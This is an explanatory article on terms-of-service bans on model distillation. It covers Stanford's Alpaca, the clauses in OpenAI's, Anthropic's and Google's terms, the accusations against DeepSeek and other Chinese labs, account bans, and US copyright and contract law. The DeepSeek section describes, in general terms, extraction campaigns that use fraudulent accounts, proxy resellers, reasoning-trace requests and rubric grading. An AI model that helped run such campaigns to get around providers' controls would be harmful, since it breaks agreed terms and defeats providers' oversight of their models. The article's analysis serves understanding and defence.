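# Terms-of-service bans on distillation and the DeepSeek accusations

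## Stanford's Alpaca and the ban on training competing models

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly forbid customers from using the models' outputs, such as text or code, to build rival models. Building a rival this way is a kind of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each include the ban in their terms of service as a competing-models clause.

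The best-known dispute over the clause began in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had broken it. More accusations followed in 2026, along with measures by the US government. Distillation of a commercial model had been public knowledge since March 2023, when a group at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on the outputs of an OpenAI model for less than $600 and published the method.

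### How distillation works

A developer first collects prompts, which are questions and instructions that cover whatever the student should be able to do. People or a model can write them. The developer then sends each prompt to the teacher and records the response, usually through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends paid requests to a model. Companies count alleged distillation in exchanges, each made up of one request and its response. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the recorded prompts and responses. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

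Fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the examples. Call the prompt x and the successive word fragments of the teacher's answer y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. At each point the student assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

The sum shrinks as the student gives more probability to the words the teacher actually used. After training on thousands of pairs, the student answers new prompts roughly as the teacher would. An older form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 2015, fits the student to the teacher's full set of probabilities rather than to the finished answer. The probabilities carry more information per example, but customers of a commercial API mostly get only the text, which is enough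 to train a student.

Distillation produces a new model, often much smaller than the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights, which are the numbers set during training that make up the model. The new model resembles the teacher on the kinds of prompts in its training data but may not on others. Distilling a model requires an account and enough money to pay for the requests, and any single request may look like ordinary use. Copying the weights would give someone the teacher itself, but if a company keeps them private, this requires a leak or a break-in.

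Plenty of distillation breaks no rule. Developers distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run. OpenAI's Services Agreement also lets business and API customers use OpenAI's outputs to fine-tune its own models through its fine-tuning service, and to build models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell those models.

### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) presented Alpaca on March 13, 2023 as a tool for academic research. University researchers wanted to study why models that follow instructions make things up or produce toxic language, but they had no easily accessible model that came close to closed models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a member of the GPT-3.5 family. Building one required a strong pretrained model and a good set of example instructions with answers. The team used the 7-billion-parameter version of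 LLaMA, which Meta had just released, as the student and text-davinci-003 as the teacher that supplied the examples.

The Stanford team adapted self-instruct, an existing method in which a language model generates training data from a small set of human-written examples. They started with 175 instructions and answers, put examples from this set into prompts, and asked text-davinci-003 for more instructions like them. This produced 52,000 unique instructions, which text-davinci-003 also answered. The API calls cost less than $500, or under a cent per example. Fine-tuning the student model took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-center chips, which would have cost less than $100 to rent from most cloud companies.

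The $600 figure is accurate, but it covers only the last stage of training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. It leaves out the researchers' time and, far more important, everything Meta spent on pretraining LLaMA.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts came from the self-instruct evaluation set, which includes email writing, social media and productivity tasks. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, and they acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. The test was small enough that a 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's share of wins runs from about 43% to 58%. The raters had also built Alpaca, and choosing between single answers is a poor way to find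 out how often a model is wrong.

The team noticed some of Alpaca's weaknesses. It made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and in one example named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, which has been Dodoma since 1974. Its answers were also typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the team attributed to the short outputs of Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003. Alpaca had therefore picked up some of its teacher's style along with the ability to follow instructions.

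Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca and gave three reasons: Meta's license for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use. Because Meta's license alone would have ruled out commercial use, it is hard to tell from Alpaca whether the competing-models clause deters anyone. The team evidently thought that a non-commercial research model complied with the clause, although OpenAI's wording contains no exception for research.

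The Stanford team was less cautious about the data than about the model weights. They asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights, but don't mention asking OpenAI about the outputs. They released the 52,000 examples along with the recipe, reasoning that once people knew how simple the recipe was, the data and code added minimal further risk. Anyone could then download the examples and train on them without opening an OpenAI account, and so without accepting OpenAI's terms.

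The public demo filtered content using OpenAI's moderation service and watermarked its output with a statistical pattern that lets others detect the text's origin with some probability. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team took the demo down on March 21, eight days after the announcement, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Neither reason concerned OpenAI's terms, and the source code stayed public.

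### What the student picks up

Alpaca's tie with text-davinci-003, for $600, suggested that a closed model's lead might be nearly worthless. Gudibande and colleagues tested that idea a couple of months later in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, much as the Stanford raters had done with Alpaca. But benchmarks of particular abilities showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily.

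They explained that the student models had copied ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its factual accuracy, and that human raters are easily fooled by style. The same explanation probably applies to Alpaca's 90 to 89 result. If the finding had held generally, companies would have had little reason to worry about distillation, because a rival would still need to build a strong base model and would gain mostly a more polished style from the outputs.

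Later work on reasoning traces changed this. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A student model trained on traces learns from the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the result, and in mathematics and programming this transfers real ability. DeepSeek prominently demonstrated this in January 2025, using its own model R1 as the teacher, so no other company's terms were at issue. It fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and a 32-billion-parameter student did better on reasoning benchmarks than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This does not quite contradict Gudibande and colleagues, who found imitation weak on tasks outside the training data, but it means that enough outputs of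 the right kind are very valuable to a competitor.

### The wording at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated March 14, 2023, forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". That was one day after the Alpaca announcement, but the prohibition was not a response to Alpaca, because the Stanford team had already cited it. The clause has hardly changed since. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, forbids customers to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

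Those 2026 terms govern ChatGPT and other services for individuals. They also forbid extracting outputs automatically, so someone who scraped ChatGPT for training data would breach them even if the student model competed with nothing. API customers are instead covered by the Services Agreement, which matters more here because the API is the natural way to collect outputs in bulk. In a version stamped 050125, apparently May 1, 2025, OpenAI bars models that compete with its "products and services", apart from the two exceptions for fine-tuning and classifiers. It separately bans reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A distiller could plausibly face a claim under both bans.

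Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a broader ban. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. Customers also may not help someone else do so.

Google has two bans, one broader than the other. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, forbid developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API, Google's counterpart to OpenAI's API. They also forbid extracting the models or their weights. Google's general terms of service (Google, 2026), effective July 30, classify any use of AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models as abuse, whether or not those models compete with Google's. This broader ban goes back at least to Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which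 barred users from using the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". If the general and service-specific terms conflict, the specific ones take precedence. It isn't obvious that they do conflict, though, since a developer could comply with both by not training any models.

| Terms | What the customer may not do | Ownership of outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, services for individuals, January 2026 | Use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | User |
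| OpenAI, business and API, version 050125 | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions | Customer |
| Anthropic, commercial | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models | Customer |
| Google, Gemini API, March 2026 | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | Google claims none |
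| Google, general, July 2026 | Use AI-generated content to develop machine learning models | Google claims none |

None of the three companies claims to own what its models write for a customer. OpenAI also assigns the customer all its rights in the output, "if any", which leaves open whether it had any. Under the competing-models clause, the customer therefore owns the text but promises not to use it to train competing models. This does not settle whether a court would enforce that promise.

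In 2023 OpenAI assigned its rights in outputs to users only if they complied with its terms. Its 2026 clause no longer has that condition, but Anthropic's does. Anthropic could perhaps argue that a distiller in breach never received its rights in the outputs. But in the same paragraph Anthropic also states that, as between the two parties and as far as the law permits, the customer owns the outputs, and it does not make that statement conditional on compliance.

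The restriction on training is also mostly one-sided. OpenAI may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT and the responses they get, unless they opt out. Google may also train on prompts and responses from the unpaid tier of the Gemini API. But Google does not use paying API customers' prompts and responses to improve its products, OpenAI needs API customers' explicit agreement to train on theirs, and Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customer content.

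### What counts as competing

The clause depends on the word "compete", which none of these terms defines. A company that trains a general chatbot on ChatGPT's answers and sells it is surely competing with OpenAI. Most other cases are less clear. A university might give its model away, as Stanford intended to do. A bank might train an assistant for its own staff and cancel its OpenAI subscription. A firm might train a translation model when the provider sells no translation product, and the provider might release one a year later. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether competition depends on what the developer intends, what the model can do, or what the developer sells. The clause also covers more each time OpenAI adds a product.

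"Develop" is also loose. Output includes code, so on a literal reading, an engineer who has ChatGPT write part of the training software for a rival model is using output to develop that model, even though no distillation has taken place.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives the fullest guidance, but it is inconsistent. Near the top, Anthropic prohibits using its services to train AI models without written permission. Further down, it lets customers train models that do not compete with its own, and lists tools for sentiment analysis, content categorization, summarization, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It then prohibits general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, and "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Distillation consists of using outputs as training targets, even when it is harmless, as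 when a customer has Claude label ten thousand product reviews as positive or negative and trains a small classifier on the labels. Read literally, the last prohibition therefore forbids much of what the list allows. A customer with a sentiment classifier is presumably safe because Anthropic names that case, but the page offers little guidance on uses it doesn't name.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the ban. The first is safety, because a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it. The second is commercial, that customers should not use Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. Both reasons apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Where only one applies, the result depends on the commercial reason, because the commercial terms use competition as the test. The ban therefore covers a carefully safeguarded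 model that competes directly with Anthropic, but not a dangerous one sold to a different market.

The clauses apply equally to foreign and American competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell general-purpose models, so any of them would break the ban by training such a model on another's outputs, however "compete" is defined. Anthropic's terms also ban building a competing product, so an OpenAI or Google engineer who used Claude to write code for a competing chatbot could be in breach even without training a model on Claude's outputs.

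## The accusations against DeepSeek and the account bans

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 competed with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek had built it from V3, a model it said cost only $5.6 million to train. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors wondered whether AI needed so much expensive hardware. The claim that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models became prominent the next day. If true, it would help explain how a little-known company had caught up so cheaply.

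### What OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News on January 28 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He also called it "possible" that DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property, but he did not detail the evidence (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

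The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024 and believed those people might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, notified OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and described an investigation that was still under way.

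OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. According to *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), a person with direct knowledge also told the newspaper that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed were DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation.

Neither company said how many accounts it had blocked, how much data the users had taken or which models the data came from. In Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company was "reviewing indications" of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to describe its evidence to the Financial Times or Fortune. DeepSeek did not respond when the Financial Times asked for comment during the Lunar New Year holiday.

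OpenAI could use its logs and account details to show that someone tied to DeepSeek had taken a lot of data, but not that DeepSeek had trained a model on it, because the training would have happened on DeepSeek's own computers. Some experts thought V3's responses suggested that it had learned from GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because by 2024 the web was full of text that people had copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages can pick up ChatGPT's habits without anyone distilling ChatGPT.

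OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them. Nolan pointed out that o1's visible answers, which also proceeded step by step, might still have helped train a rival.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

OpenAI went further in a February 12, 2026 memo to the US House Select Committee on China. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had developed code to collect outputs "for distillation" (quoted in The News). OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers and accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, Taipei Times (2026) reported. DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

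The suspects were now DeepSeek employees, whereas in January 2025 they had been people who might have links to the company. Their purpose is harder to establish, since AI companies also query rivals' models in bulk to test them. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for users who score its models' responses, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Those patterns suggest distillation, though a large testing program could show some of them too.

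Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said that DeepSeek asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning and had it grade answers against a rubric, which would let DeepSeek use Claude's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. It said DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from topics that the Chinese government censors.

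Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the company. These details are much more specific than anything OpenAI had said in 2025, and the shared payment methods are hard to explain innocently. But Anthropic did not release the underlying records. It also did not date DeepSeek's exchanges or name a DeepSeek model trained on them, so its evidence that DeepSeek used Claude is stronger than its evidence about what DeepSeek did with the outputs.

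Anthropic had more information about MiniMax's campaign because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Lichtenberg (2026) covered the accusations in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, the day after Anthropic made them, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three companies. Anthropic later made similar accusations against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in a letter in June 2026 and a threat intelligence report in September.

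### The joint advisory and its dates

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also alleged that Alibaba had distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve skills such as software engineering. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

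According to the agencies, DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for models including R1. They did not say how many exchanges or accounts DeepSeek had used. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already said that the figure covered only the model's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

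The agencies recommended that US companies detect and act against suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. They also advised subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that the responses are less useful for training. Finally, they recommended that model developers, cloud platforms and services that pass requests on to several models share intelligence with each other.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. However, DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the table compares each American model's release date with that of the next version of R1 or V3.

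| Model that DeepSeek allegedly distilled | Public release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | V3 update, March 24, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
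| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 1, 2025 |

The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI did not use. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain some of the list. The R1 update of May 2025 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that some developers claimed at the time that DeepSeek had used Gemini. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, every model on the list came out before a version it could have helped train, although some of the gaps are only six days or two weeks, which is very little time to collect outputs and train on them.

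Even if the advisory meant later versions of R1 and V3, its time window would still be wrong. DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic released it at the end of September, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also came out too late. The most charitable reading is that the agencies merged several campaigns under the names R1 and V3 and got the end date wrong. The distillation could still have happened, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust the advisory's account of which outputs went into which model.

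The list also has little bearing on the original R1, the model that caused the alarm. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini were available early enough to have been used to train it, and none of them was a reasoning model. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which the agencies did not list.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek has mostly answered through its research. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in Nature on September 17, 2025, describes how they trained R1. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues wrote that they pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no added synthetic data. They acknowledged that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They said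 they did not "intentionally" include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

That statement concerns pretraining, but most of the suspicion is about the later stages of training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

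One experiment in the paper makes the denial more plausible. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek evidently did not need o1's reasoning traces to reach roughly that level in mathematics. However, the base model's training data included plenty of worked mathematics from the web, some of which may have come from OpenAI's models.

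DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than the accusations. DeepSeek denied using reasoning examples from OpenAI in the original R1, but the denial does not cover the use of Claude to grade answers or anything DeepSeek did for later models. DeepSeek's denial about R1 and Anthropic's accusation about Claude could therefore both be true.

DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT License and expressly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs, which OpenAI forbids for its own models. DeepSeek is at least consistent, but allowing others to distil R1 doesn't give it permission to distil anyone else's model.

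The scores of R1's own student models show how much ability reasoning traces can transfer. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, while its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. A student with only 7 billion parameters solved 55.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Each AIME problem has a single numerical answer, so a confident style can't raise a model's score, whereas it could have swayed the raters who compared Alpaca's answers.

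### How much DeepSeek could have gained

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, a figure that also appears in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted equal about 19% of that. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's count held 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they held 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, or about 0.01% to 0.025% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining data.

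CNAS compared the total with R1's fine-tuning data, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. It wrote that the extracted tokens would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal split would give each company only 8 to 21 times as much, and the split was far from equal. DeepSeek's 1% share would equal 22% to 59% of R1's fine-tuning data.

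None of these ratios measures how much DeepSeek gained. The 150,000 exchanges may have had nothing to do with R1, since the earliest Claude model that the agencies listed for DeepSeek came out a month after R1. DeepSeek might also have discarded many responses instead of training on them. A grade from Claude gives a student model no text to imitate but can still steer reinforcement learning. A few thousand excellent solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than a million solutions to easy problems, and pretraining tokens serve a different purpose from either. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected.

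Measuring the gain properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explained that no outsider can do this because the starting model, DeepSeek's own data and the distilled data are all unavailable, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argued that the campaigns must be worthwhile, since otherwise they would be "a remarkable strategic error" by companies that had invested heavily in them. That argument is reasonable for MiniMax but weak for DeepSeek. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet's output in 2025, DeepSeek's known exchanges would have cost between $21,000 and $56,000, and a company might spend that much on something that barely helps.

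The three agencies nevertheless described distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. The public evidence on DeepSeek fits Toner's view better, because R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's solutions and DeepSeek's known use of Claude was small.

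### What account bans do

An account ban immediately cuts off that account's access to the model and forces the distiller to find another way to get access. It cannot recover outputs the distiller has already saved or undo training on them. The holders of the accounts that OpenAI and Microsoft blocked in 2024 kept the data they had collected. If they worked for DeepSeek, the ban evidently did not stop the company from releasing R1 within months.

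Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so DeepSeek had no permitted access that a ban could remove. Anthropic says the labs instead went through proxy resellers, which resell access to a model and hide who is using it. A ban then closes the reseller's account, but the lab remains the reseller's customer. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

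Spreading the work across many accounts also makes each one look ordinary. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern shows up only when someone compares many accounts, and no single company sees all of them. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers.

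OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 memo that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its crackdowns. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This should help them link accounts across their services, though it may not reveal who is behind a reseller. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

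Toner warned that many of the measures available for stricter detection would probably flag legitimate activity too and obstruct normal customers. The agencies' advice to alter responses makes such mistakes worse in one respect, because a customer who gets subtly worse answers may keep paying for them without finding out, while one whom OpenAI bans by mistake at least knows about it and can complain.

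## Whether a court would enforce the ban

A provider can close an account without going to court. To get damages, or an order that a rival stop using a model, it must show a court that the rival violated its legal rights. Henderson and Lemley found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that no AI company had yet sought either remedy for a breach of its terms of use. They suspect the companies have held back because they might lose. Predictions about the competing-models clause rest largely on older cases about song lyrics, phone listings and insurance quotes.

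### Who owns an output

Copyright would be a provider's best legal tool, because it binds even people who never agreed to the terms of service. But US copyright protects only works with a human author. Thaler v. Perlmutter arose after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, an appeals court affirmed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had told the Office that no person contributed to the picture, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

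In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over an output to make them its authors. A user can still own human-written text that remains recognizable in the output, as well as creative editing or arrangement. In 2023, as Henderson and Lemley recount, the Office had similarly compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose its rhymes or words.

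The provider's claim is even weaker than the user's, because a distiller normally writes its own prompts, so most of the human expression in an exchange belongs to the distiller. OpenAI therefore probably had no rights to assign to its customers, and it has given away any it did have. Anthropic assigns rights only to customers who comply with its terms, but that condition hardly helps if it has no rights to withhold.

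A provider can own the software and documentation that its staff write. It might also claim the model's weights, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers them, because an automated process sets the numbers and copyright excludes purely functional material. Distillation copies neither the software nor the weights.

### Training a competitor on copyrighted text

The outcome could be very different if people had written the outputs. Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first dispute over fair use in AI training to reach oral argument in a federal appeals court, according to *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026). Fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. Ross built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of their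 questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

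The ruling gives providers little help against distillers, even though a distiller that trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers also uses a competitor's material to compete with it. Unlike Westlaw's headnotes, which its editors wrote, Claude's answers have no human author. If nobody owns the answers, a distiller would not need fair use, which is a defense to copyright infringement.

The ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS may hurt AI companies in the suits that authors and publishers have brought against them. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in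 only a few ways. Ross's system returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text, so the ruling does not settle the cases about chatbots.

### The promise not to compete

Without copyright, a provider would turn to contract law. The easiest step would be showing that a contract exists. Most US courts enforce online terms if the website gives users reasonable notice of them, and anyone who opens a Claude account must accept Anthropic's terms. A person who never logs in may not have agreed to any terms. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in. API customers need an account, so they can rarely use this defense.

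Preemption is a harder problem for providers. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright infringement claim. Preemption can also cover material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts in a book. Congress left such material free for anyone to use, and a state would undo that choice by giving someone control over it.

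Henderson and Lemley rely heavily on Genius v. Google. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. Genius accused Google of displaying copied transcriptions in search results. It did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract, and in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, since an AI company would also be using a contract to control text it doesn't own.

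OpenAI's ban resembles Genius's less than Henderson and Lemley suggest. Genius forbade copying, while OpenAI lets customers copy and publish their outputs and forbids only using them to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley answer that the clause controls "derivative use", which copyright law already governs. But they argue elsewhere that a trained model is rarely a derivative work of its training data, because a derivative work must be substantially similar to a particular original. If they are right, a promise not to train a model is not obviously equivalent to anything in the Copyright Act. The Second Circuit also decided the Genius case in a summary order, which does not bind later courts.

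ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the best precedent for the providers. ProCD compiled phone listings, which copyright did not protect, and sold them on discs under a license that forbade commercial use by ordinary consumers. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license, reasoning that copyright restricts everyone while a contract restricts only the people who make it, so contract rights are not equivalent to copyright. An AI company could similarly argue that it spent a lot of money to produce something useful and sold it on conditions the buyer accepted.

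Courts in several other regions follow ProCD, but Henderson and Lemley count the Second, Sixth and "perhaps" the Ninth Circuit against it. In 2017, Guy Rub, a legal scholar they cite, listed the Ninth as following ProCD. The uncertainty about the Ninth Circuit matters because it includes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) added another obstacle. X had sued over the collection and sale of public posts from its social network. William Alsup, a California judge, held that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, a separate ground from the equivalent-rights test. X had only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts, and enforcing its terms would have overridden fair use and restricted material that Congress left open. Henderson and Lemley think the competing-models clause fails for the same reasons.

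However, X was trying to control posts that its users had written and anyone could read. OpenAI generates an output for one customer, who pays for it and has agreed to conditions. Alsup also said he was not concerned with a contract negotiated between sophisticated parties. A standard API agreement falls between such a contract and X's terms. An enterprise contract that an AI company negotiated with a large customer would be easier to defend.

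Providers could also argue that the Copyright Act's express preemption rule doesn't override their contract, because the rule applies only to works of the general kind that copyright covers and machine-written text isn't that kind of work. This argument gets stronger as their copyright claim gets weaker. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge in a footnote that no court had directly decided whether machine-written text qualifies. They expect it to, because facts have no human author either and preemption still covers them when they appear in a book.

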